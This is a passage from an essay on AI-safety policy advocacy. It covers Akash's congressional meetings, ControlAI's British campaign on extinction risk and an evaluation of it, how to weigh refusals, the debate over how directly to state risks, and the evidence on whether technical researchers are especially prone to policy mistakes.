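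Far fewer intended to do anything. Many were glad that somebody else was thinking about the problem. About one office in ten told him that its member was very interested and might introduce a bill or play a central part in someone else's. He counted roughly four staffers, or 6 to 8 percent of his meetings, who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help move legislation. He thinks finding and getting to know them was probably most of what the trip achieved. If he had judged the trip by people's friendliness, he would have thought it an almost complete success.

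Most of what he would change is practical. He would bring draft legislation, because staffers seemed to take people more seriously if they had some. He would make his written response to the government, which ran to more than 20 pages, much shorter. He would have a printed one-page summary from the first day, rather than making one halfway through, and he would bring business cards. He would also change his message to emphasise loss of control over AI, which he had mentioned as one item in a longer list of threats and rarely made his main point.

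In a later comment on his account, Akash updated this advice. Officials now accept that AI matters for national security, so he no longer thinks spending a meeting on that is as useful. He recommends explaining specific ways AI could go wrong, especially misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and pairing each explanation with a concrete proposal, such as a memo asking a particular agency to take a particular action. He also wants people to explain why the usual American answer to a dangerous technology, developing it before an adversary does, may not work when the danger comes from the technology itself.

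The same comment advises people to argue from American interests, because American officials will judge any proposal that way. Akash had therefore become more direct about the danger and more willing to adapt the reasons for acting on it to the audience. A newcomer can do both by telling an official exactly what she fears and giving the reasons that matter most to that official.

Before the trip, however, he had helped draft the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that García Martínez shows to parliamentarians, and this had more effect than any of his meetings. At the time he wondered what another open letter could achieve. He later guessed that his contribution had mattered more than 100 times as much as many of the other things he did.

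### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

That sentence became the opening of ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament. The campaign statement first reports the experts' warning about extinction. It adds that superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, would compromise national and global security. It then calls on Britain to deliver the binding regulation it had promised for the most powerful AI.

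Several staffers and MPs told García Martínez the same thing when her team first showed them the statement: "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." She found this discouraging and sometimes believed it.

García Martínez held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, including 140 introductory briefings. She met parliamentarians in 126 of those briefings and only their staff in the other 14. MPs made up 42 percent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent. The team started with no contacts in Parliament.

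The first few signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters couldn't point to colleagues who had already signed. Support then grew steadily from about 10 names to 40 or 50. After that, new signatures took less effort to get, as supporters introduced their colleagues and more constituents wrote in. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had briefed had signed, and by February 2026 the campaign had more than 100 supporters.

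So the forecast was wrong, but it was reasonable given the early refusals. The statement is also milder than the forecast implies, because it attributes the warning to the people who made it. A cautious MP can sign it and later say she was only noting what experts had said, so a signature alone doesn't show how much of the warning a lawmaker believes. Some parliamentarians clearly go further. In January 2026, one peer urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

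García Martínez also credits causes outside the campaign. Sexualised deepfakes had made the harms of AI hard for parliamentarians to ignore, and people could see the technology advancing in everyday life.

### How good was the result?

The most detailed outside evaluation is a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza, but it isn't fully independent. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and was co-founded by some ControlAI staff. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The post discloses all of this.

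By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff had worked on the British briefings, which came to a little over 160 meetings. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign when they came to a meeting signed. Even if that rate applied to every meeting, the meetings would account for only about 80 signatures, so roughly 45 people must have signed without a briefing. This fits García Martínez's account of support spreading from one parliamentarian to the next.

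The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight earlier British campaigns and puts its speed at or near the top. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that lgonza thinks is probably the closest match, gained the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gained the support of about 94 a year.

ControlAI compares less well if only MPs are counted. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI's Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two houses, so it had roughly 46 MPs after 16 months. But the People's Pledge had well-connected leaders, a sympathetic press and majority public support, and ControlAI began with none of these. Also, lgonza and the co-author chose the comparison campaigns themselves, and a signature meant something different in each.

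A campaign can also collect signatures without changing the law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which is easy for an MP to do, but the government then brought in a climate bill that became law in 2008. ControlAI hasn't had a comparable success. Its most committed supporter is probably Alex Sobel, a Labour MP. In March 2026, he and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency.

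In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drew up the bill, and that bills from individual members very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham supporting the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government called it the wrong approach. Earlier in the year, the government had told the Lords it would legislate "where necessary" and carefully, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) adds that the government was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

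Most of the campaign's supporters are backbenchers, who can put pressure on ministers but can't decide what the government does. AI companies and their allies concentrate on the ministers. According to the evaluation, they had at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. To know whether the campaign was changing policy, a researcher would have to watch what ministers did rather than how quickly the list of signatures grew.

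### How many refusals should change a plan?

When García Martínez gets discouraging feedback, she asks how many people it came from. That is a sensible question, because a few refusals can easily happen by chance. Suppose one lawmaker in three would sign a statement if asked, as in her first 70 or so briefings. Each lawmaker then has a two-thirds chance of refusing, so the chance that the first two both refuse is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44 percent. The chance of *n* refusals in a row is (2/3)ⁿ.

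The table compares this with a much less popular statement, which only one lawmaker in 20 would sign.

| Refusals in a row | Chance if 1 in 3 would sign | Chance if 1 in 20 would sign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 90% | 2 |
| 5 | 13% | 77% | 6 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 60% | 35 |

Even a very successful message would get two refusals nearly half the time, so two refusals give a newcomer little reason to rewrite hers. Ten refusals are much stronger evidence, because they are about 35 times more likely with an unpopular message than with a very successful one.

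These figures are based on the assumptions, neither quite true, that every lawmaker has the same chance of signing and decides independently. Members of the same party talk to each other, and many wait to see who signs first. The researcher may also make the same mistake in every meeting for a week. Long runs of refusals are therefore more common than the figures in the table would imply, so ten refusals from one group of friends are weaker evidence than ten from people who have never discussed the subject.

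The warnings about the word "extinction" were forecasts of what other people would do, not refusals. The forecasters probably all relied on the same received wisdom, so five such forecasts may be little better evidence than one. García Martínez recommends trying new arguments on staffers, who ask more questions and are candid about what they don't understand. That makes them good judges of whether an explanation is clear. Their predictions about a few hundred politicians deserve less trust, and asking some of those politicians to sign is a better test.

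The right number of meetings also depends on what the researcher is looking for. If about four in 60 staffers are potential strong allies, as Akash found, a researcher who holds 15 meetings has a 36 percent chance of finding none.

Some feedback is worth acting on even if only one person gives it. If a staffer says that an agency has no legal power to collect the proposed reports, the researcher can look up the statute, and if he is right, she should change the proposal that day. One person's feedback is also enough to justify an improvement that is easy to make. García Martínez started bringing up her request earlier in meetings after one parliamentarian interrupted her.

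She changes minor things on limited evidence but demands much more evidence before she gives up a message she cares about. This is sensible up to a point, but people can care just as much about ideas that are wrong. The Center for AI Policy pressed for its licensing bill through hundreds of meetings and apparently never found a sponsor. Advocates whose persistence succeeded are also more likely to write about it than those who spent two years on a hopeless message.

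It is safer to choose a stopping rule before the first meeting. For example, the security researcher could switch to her first fallback if fewer than two of the first 20 offices ask to see her wording. If one office in three is interested, she has a 0.3 percent chance of switching by mistake. If the true rate is one in 20, she has about a 74 percent chance of switching. She may still persist if the rule is met, but she will have to explain to herself why it no longer applies.

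### The dispute over directness

Advocates disagree about how openly to discuss the most extreme risks. Some advise newcomers to start with issues politicians already care about, such as children's online safety, deepfakes and misinformation. Officials hear from many people with alarming claims or hidden motives, and a stranger who opens with human extinction can sound like one of them. If she first helps with a deepfake bill, officials learn that she is reliable and may listen when she raises something larger. The defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws gives this view some support, since concern about children and musicians did much more to win that vote than concern about superintelligence.

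García Martínez takes the opposite view, arguing that an advocate who believes AI could cause extinction helps nobody by hiding that belief. If she has to change her message to avoid upsetting someone, she has lost the chance to persuade him of the real problem, and she will probably lose his trust too once he notices that other people heard a different version. A softened message can also waste the meeting. If an office has 45 minutes for AI and she spends them on deepfakes, the staffer will reasonably conclude that deepfakes are what worries her.

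Akash uses "high-directness advocacy" to mean trying mainly to convey what you believe, rather than what your audience will receive well. He found that the culture of AI policy discouraged it, and he thinks this slowed new efforts considerably. He concedes that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were completely direct.

ControlAI's record shows that an open warning about extinction can win public support from many British parliamentarians. We don't know whether a softer message would have won less, because nobody tried both on similar groups of lawmakers. An American member of Congress may also risk more by speaking out than a British peer, who never faces an election. García Martínez reports that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 midterm elections to unseat politicians they saw as insufficiently supportive of AI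 development.

Advice about what officials will tolerate also goes out of date. Raising a ban or a pause with congressional staffers tended to end Green-Lowe's meetings. But in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were introducing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Pinsent Masons thought the bill unlikely to gain traction. Even so, a researcher who had learned two years earlier never to mention a ban would by then be more cautious than some of the people she was briefing.

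Adapting is a mistake when it gives a staffer a false idea of what the researcher believes or wants. She can change the length, order, examples or amount of jargon without doing that, and she can work on deepfakes if she thinks they matter. It becomes misleading if she uses a deepfake bill to gain access and conceals her main purpose. She can ask herself whether the staffer would feel misled after reading her published work. She can usually prevent this with one sentence, such as "My biggest worry is that we lose control of these systems, but I can also help with your deepfake bill." The staffer can then choose which to discuss.

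Newcomers may also adapt their pitch to wrong assumptions about the listener. García Martínez expected to need quite different approaches in meetings with Labour and Conservative politicians, but party mattered less than whether someone had studied computer science, worked on environmental problems or had a child in the technology industry. Akash likewise thinks some people are too sure they know what Republicans and Democrats believe about AI. Reading what a member has said in debates is better than guessing from their party. García Martínez suggests keeping about 80 percent of a pitch constant and using the other 20 percent to try new arguments and examples, which makes it easier to tell which change made a difference.

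### Two newcomers who need opposite advice

Whether a newcomer should persist or adapt depends partly on which mistake she is making. Zwetsloot told Schneider that different people "need to hear almost the opposite thing". For example, a newcomer who thinks a good explanation will bring everyone on board has enough ambition but needs patience, some humility about how the system works, and a willingness to compromise.

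The other kind of newcomer wants to serve the public and expects somebody to tell her how. She joins an office with no clear agenda and spends two years responding to whatever requests come in. She may have been useful every day without changing anything. Zwetsloot would push her to decide what she wants to be different in two years.

He describes a related problem among academics, who often want to understand their subject a little better before they move into policy. They don't realise how hard it is to find the relevant questions from outside policy, or how much they could contribute just by knowing what they don't know. A colleague of his, a former congressional fellow, says that a staffer's job is to "mobilize expertise" rather than to be the expert.

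A newcomer can look for signs of either problem in her notes from her last ten meetings.

| What to check | Signs of overconfidence | Signs of too much deference |
|---|---|---|
| The notes | They record her own arguments but not what each office wanted | They record what each office wanted but not what she asked for |
| Refusals | She thinks the official didn't understand | She assumes the official must be right |
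| The proposal | Nobody's comments have changed it | It has changed after almost every meeting |
| Concessions | She can't name anything she would give up | She can't name anything she would refuse to give up |

Some newcomers dismiss sound feedback and also overreact to weak feedback. A researcher may refuse to hear that her definition is unclear, then abandon her whole proposal because one staffer said the timing was bad. She should take the first comment seriously because she can check it for herself. The second is one person's guess, which isn't enough reason to drop the proposal.

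People are also drawn to the advice they need least. An overconfident researcher will enjoy the story of ControlAI ignoring its early critics, and a deferential one will readily agree that she should be more humble. It helps to get feedback from someone who has no reason to be polite. Before his meetings, Akash role-played with policymakers he already knew and asked them for blunt criticism. Zwetsloot recommends talking to people only a year or two ahead, because senior people often forget what it was like to start. The security researcher could show her notes to a fellow who arrived in the state capital last year and ask which column they belong in.

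## How strong is the evidence that technical researchers are especially prone to these mistakes?

Practitioners who warn technical researchers about these mistakes often claim that the mistakes happen, that they do harm, and that technical researchers make them more often than lawyers, economists or political scientists who are equally new to policy. These three claims need different evidence, so it is reasonable to accept one and doubt another.

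A few credible cases show that these mistakes happen, including some reported by the people who made them. Akash, for example, regretted sending the government a response of more than 20 pages. Nobody has counted how often technical researchers make such mistakes. Spohn and colleagues found that research documents rarely reported costs, but they didn't study machine-learning researchers.

The evidence that these mistakes do harm varies in strength. Experiments suggest that when an estimate proves wrong, people lose more trust in a source that gave a firm number than in one that gave a range, and that congressional offices use more research when someone introduces them to researchers. The harm from proposing too much is less clear, since SB 1047 failed but may have made SB 53 possible. Most proposals also fail no matter who makes them. Even American cities whose own staff had helped to test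 letters and emails shelved most of them, so a newcomer's failed proposal is weak evidence that she did something wrong.

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares newcomers to AI policy by professional background. The claim that technical researchers are especially prone to these mistakes therefore depends on practitioners' impressions and on studies of other groups.

### The same advice for everyone

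Other academics get mostly the same advice, which suggests that these mistakes aren't peculiar to technical researchers. *The dos and don'ts of influencing policy* (Oliver and Cairney, 2019) reviews published advice on how academics and policymakers should work together. In the summer of 2018, Oliver and Cairney searched Scopus, Web of Science, Google Scholar and selected websites and journals. They kept 86 of about 2,200 results, mainly blog posts, letters and editorials, many of them by people who had moved between universities and government.

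Oliver and Cairney condensed the advice into eight recommendations. In a later post for UPEN, a network of universities that work with policymakers, they added a caution to each.

| Recommendation | Caution |
|---|---|
| Do high-quality research | Officials may define quality differently, and may care more about relevance |
| Make it relevant and readable | A one-page summary may have no effect, because political actors fit evidence to their audience's beliefs |
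| Understand how policy is made | Anyone who does may wonder why they ever expected it to be "evidence based" |
| Be accessible, and engage routinely, flexibly and humbly | This takes heavy investment and institutional support, and may mean cooperating with people whose views one deeply dislikes |
| Decide whether to be an issue advocate or an honest broker | Working closely with officials blurs the line |
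| Build relationships, with ground rules | The two sides are rarely equal, and others may set the rules |
| Be "entrepreneurial", or find someone who is | Most entrepreneurs fail, and their surroundings matter more than their skill |
| Keep asking whether to engage and whether it is working | Governments and universities usually decide this, while researchers bear the costs |

The complaints about technical researchers all have counterparts in this literature. Its advice to academics includes learning procedure, building relationships, communicating uncertainty, agreeing with officials on what is confidential, and accepting that research rarely turns into a ready-made policy. Oliver and Cairney found much the same advice in gerontology, ecology and economics. They also call this advice consistent over 80 years, although the oldest publication they included dates from 1971.

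People evidently think academics in many fields make these mistakes. But the review collected advice, not data on how often people make mistakes, so it can't show whether computer scientists make more of them than gerontologists. It also contains little about newcomers to policy from law firms or election campaigns.

Oliver and Cairney find much of the advice vague and some of it contradictory. For instance, one publication encourages scientists to speak for their whole field, while another warns them to stick to their own expertise. The people giving the advice rarely test whether it works, and they often cite each other, sometimes in identical words, so the 86 publications amount to far fewer than 86 independent observations. *A more social science*, which reports a survey of ecologists, describes the literature on scientists' engagement in policy as "strong on speculation and weak on evidence".

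The advice also concentrates on what one person can do. *How should academics engage in policymaking to achieve impact?* (Cairney and Oliver, 2018) contrasts this with research on policymaking, which pays more attention to who has authority, which groups officials already listen to, and whether an event has created an opportunity for change. A researcher can write clearly and meet the right people for ten years without such an opportunity arising. If she then reads a list of tips, she may conclude that she lacked some skill.

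Much of the advice comes from people who consider themselves successful. In the UPEN post, Cairney and Oliver describe most of the writers as high-status white men in rich countries who have good support and fairly easy access to officials. Emailing the minister may well work for a famous professor who recommends it. Junior researchers risk more by spending time on policy, and women and people of colour are more likely to face abuse for it. Martin (2025) similarly complains that much of the literature focuses on a few unusual "stars" and neglects institutions.

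Cairney and Oliver noticed that readers mostly used their articles to promote the eight recommendations rather than the criticism, and wrote that they themselves had "become part of the problem".

Better evaluation of training might have shown by now whether technical researchers are especially prone to these mistakes. Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *What works to promote research-policy engagement?*, identified 1,923 activities that 513 organisations ran to bring researchers and policymakers together. They found evaluations of only nine of the 253 that aimed to build researchers' skills. If the others had tested participants at the start and recorded their backgrounds, we might know whether engineers begin further behind than economists. When introducing their own evaluation, *The Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) programme in England*, Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver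 (2025) still found little evidence on what works, how or for whom.

### Comparisons with other professions

One survey compares disciplines on the deficit model. In *The lure of rationality* (2016), Simis, Madden and colleagues asked 254 biologists, physical scientists and social scientists at a large American university how important knowledge is in shaping the public's attitudes to nanotechnology. They treated a high rating as a sign of deficit-model thinking.

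If technical training encouraged the deficit model, physical scientists should have leaned towards it more than social scientists. The two groups didn't differ detectably, although biologists leaned further towards it. Scientists of any kind who respected social science leaned towards it slightly less, but this result was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Discipline, age, sex, religion, politics and respect for social science together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in the answers.

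Only a fifth of the faculty replied, and someone's opinions about the public may not predict how she treats a staffer. Still, the result differs from an earlier survey, cited by Simis and colleagues, in which experts on science communication named bench scientists and engineers as most likely to hold the deficit model. The faculty survey had no separate category for engineers, so the experts may be right about them. But the disagreement gives some reason to doubt impressions of whole professions, including practitioners' impressions of AI researchers.

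*Prior Experience and State Legislative Effectiveness* (Hansen and Treul, 2024) compared people by occupation, but it studied elected state legislators rather than advisers. Lawyers were the only occupational group that seemed better than their colleagues at advancing bills, so if technical researchers do worse than lawyers, most other people may too. Engineers would be hard to compare reliably because only 22 of the 7,523 state legislators in 2025 were engineers, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Declining STEM Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (2025).

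Citations in policy documents also differ by discipline, but the difference may not reflect researchers' skill. An interviewee from Overton, which tracks these citations, says in Social Science Space's *Why Social Science?* (2024) that policy documents rarely cite the natural and physical sciences but cite social science everywhere. A paper on protein folding, for example, will probably go uncited because ministers don't make decisions about protein folding.

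Economists have advised governments for generations, and they attract some of the same complaints. *Economics versus Politics* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2013) argues that standard economic advice ignores politics. An economist who sees a trade union pushing up its members' wages will usually recommend limiting its power. But unions have also helped create democracies and counterbalanced large employers. Weakening a union may therefore give already powerful groups more influence over later policies, which can harm the economy more than the high wages did.

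Marron (2013), in *Should Economists Pay More Attention to Politics?*, admits to a similar mistake in his own work. When he evaluates a carbon tax, he adds up its costs and benefits and may think about changes that could win it a coalition, but he doesn't usually ask how the tax would shift power between the coal and nuclear industries. This is a milder mistake than publishing a licensing plan without asking who would sponsor it, so economists may share the failing to a lesser degree.

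Overclaiming isn't confined to technical people either. Manski, an economist, drew many of his examples of false certainty from economic forecasts. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions about political and economic events for almost 20 years. The experts did better than other people but worse than simple algorithms. A degree in politics may not help much with the practical side of the work, either. An acquaintance who was about to launch a campaign told García Martínez, "Studying political science didn't prepare me for this at all."

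These examples don't show that every profession makes the mistakes equally often, and the size of the gap may well depend on the mistake. A lawyer has probably read more statutes than a machine-learning researcher and would be less likely to ask an agency to amend an Act of Congress, while a technical researcher is less likely to misread a benchmark.

### Who reports the mistakes

Practitioners who observe these mistakes accurately may still wrongly conclude that technical researchers are more prone to them, simply because they work with more technical researchers. Suppose a fellowship director watches 30 technical researchers and 10 lawyers start work, and 60% of each group rely too much on argument. She would see 18 technical researchers and 6 lawyers make this mistake, so three quarters of the people she saw make it would be technical, even though the two groups were equally prone to it.

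Many of the people who describe these mistakes mostly see a selected group. Horizon chooses its fellows for their technical knowledge. Career advisers such as Brundage and 80,000 Hours hear mostly from people who want help, and less from those who settled into policy work without it. Garg managed a White House team that came mostly from research. His remark that he saw "no good correlation" between scientific and policy skill is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because he should have seen a negative correlation if being a better scientist made someone worse at policy. He was comparing scientists with each other, though, so we can't use his remark to compare them with lawyers.

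Hindsight probably makes the stories tidier. Zwetsloot told his story about the $5 billion aircraft-carrier contract about eight years after hearing it at a lunch. A sensible question from an engineer that day would have been less worth retelling. After an ambitious bill fails, its ambition looks like the obvious cause, even if more modest bills failed in the same session.

The practitioners also have interests that could bias their accounts. Horizon trains technical people for policy, so it benefits if employers think those people need training. But it also needs employers to think they are worth hiring, which gives it a reason not to exaggerate their weaknesses. Green-Lowe ran an advocacy group and García Martínez works for one, and both argue that advocacy should get more resources.

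The reports aren't fully independent, either. Moss and Chilson gave their accounts to Horizon, and Schneider interviewed both Garg and Horizon's director. People who work together may agree because they have seen the same thing or because they have heard each other's stories. The agreement would be more convincing if it were shared by a few people who had never met the others, such as committee staff who regularly receive memos from both lawyers and engineers.

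### Cases that don't fit

The Center for AI Policy spent two years on a licensing bill that apparently never found a sponsor, but a lawyer ran the organization, and one of its internal problems was a shortage of technical expertise. Its experience is therefore weak evidence that technical people are especially prone to getting politics wrong.

A former CAIP staff member, writing about its closure, reports that several people thought the group's biggest mistake was hiring too quickly. Some employees ended up in jobs that didn't suit them, while the group still lacked important skills, including technical ones. A restructuring helped in some ways but left several people in the wrong roles. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the group's mission, and two founding members left early. The writer wants donors to give more to advocacy and partly blames them for the closure, but he says people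 familiar with the funding persuaded him to give more weight to CAIP's own mistakes. That concession weakens his case against the donors, which makes this part of his account more believable.

Think tanks have many of the same problems with researchers of all kinds. A defence analyst who has worked in think tanks for eight years says policy research can fail by being inaccurate, unclear, hard to use, or irrelevant to any important subject or decision, or by never reaching the person deciding. It also often arrives too late, he says, because think tanks and their sponsors can be slow and some of the work involves classified material.

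The analyst also describes researchers who forget their audience, let funders compromise their independence, or write without talking to anyone outside their workplace. Many ask for feedback, he says, but object when it is negative or would take time to act on. In one case, a senior defence researcher wrote an assessment of American and Chinese military competition for a top Pentagon official, who found it useful but a bit hard to read. After a graphic designer helped with a second version, staff at the Pentagon and in Congress began sharing it widely. The analyst doesn't report his colleagues' backgrounds, so some may have been technical researchers. But he presents these as common failures of policy researchers and doesn't suggest that scientists make them more often.

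Some technical researchers also do policy work well. García Martínez says that colleagues at ControlAI with scientific and technical research backgrounds are doing excellent work informing lawmakers and the public. She is praising her own team and wants more people to take up advocacy, but her examples are enough to disprove the idea that technical people can't do this work. She has heard technical researchers say that their own training makes them "ill-suited to speak to lawmakers". Warnings about typical mistakes could easily discourage the more modest researchers, who are probably not the ones who most need them.

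### Inexperience, weak institutions and money

Inexperience alone, rather than technical habits, could explain many of the mistakes. A lawyer in her first month in Washington may not know which subcommittee funds NIST either. Garg says fellows ask completely different questions after two months, which suggests that they quickly learned at least part of what they lacked. A habit built over ten years of research would probably take longer to change.

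Technical researchers may also start in jobs where beginners' mistakes are more visible. A new political science graduate often starts by drafting constituent letters, which a supervisor checks. A machine-learning researcher with a doctorate may go straight to briefing a committee's staff, because she is the only person available who understands the model. If both overstate something in their first week, far more people will notice her mistake. Those people may blame her technical background, when the more important difference was that nobody checked her work.

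Weak institutions make policy work harder to learn and failure more likely. A former CAIP staff member counted more than ten programmes that train people for AI safety research and none that prepares them to go directly into advocacy. Many government offices have nobody with time to follow AI, so even a well-prepared researcher may find no one there who can use her work.

Good preparation doesn't guarantee a job. One former software developer in Canada took a master's degree in international affairs, completed a government internship, and wrote research summaries for a senior civil servant every couple of weeks. Advisers recommend roughly this path, but the developer applied for many jobs and got no interviews. The developer blames both a lack of policy experience and a shortage of jobs.

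A mistake does more harm to a group with less money. According to figures that García Martínez quotes from Green-Lowe, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. CAIP never had more than ten full-time staff. Many of those lobbyists presumably worked on other subjects, but a company can recover from a bad meeting by sending someone else the next week, while a small group may have only one person who knows the office. CAIP's former staff member is 90 percent confident that direct advocacy gets between 1 and 15 percent of spending on AI safety. Someone he consulted who knows the funding gave a best guess of 2.5 percent.

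A fellowship that takes both lawyers and technical researchers could test how much background matters. It could ask them all for a one-page memo on the same bill in their first week and another after six months. Staffers who didn't know who wrote each memo would check whether it named a plausible sponsor, gave a cost and stated the evidence accurately. If the technical researchers started behind the lawyers and caught up, they would mostly have lacked something that a few months in the job can teach. If they stayed behind, their research habits would be a more likely cause.

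If 60 percent of technical researchers and 40 percent of lawyers made a particular mistake, a study would need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Several fellowships would probably have to combine their classes to get that many.
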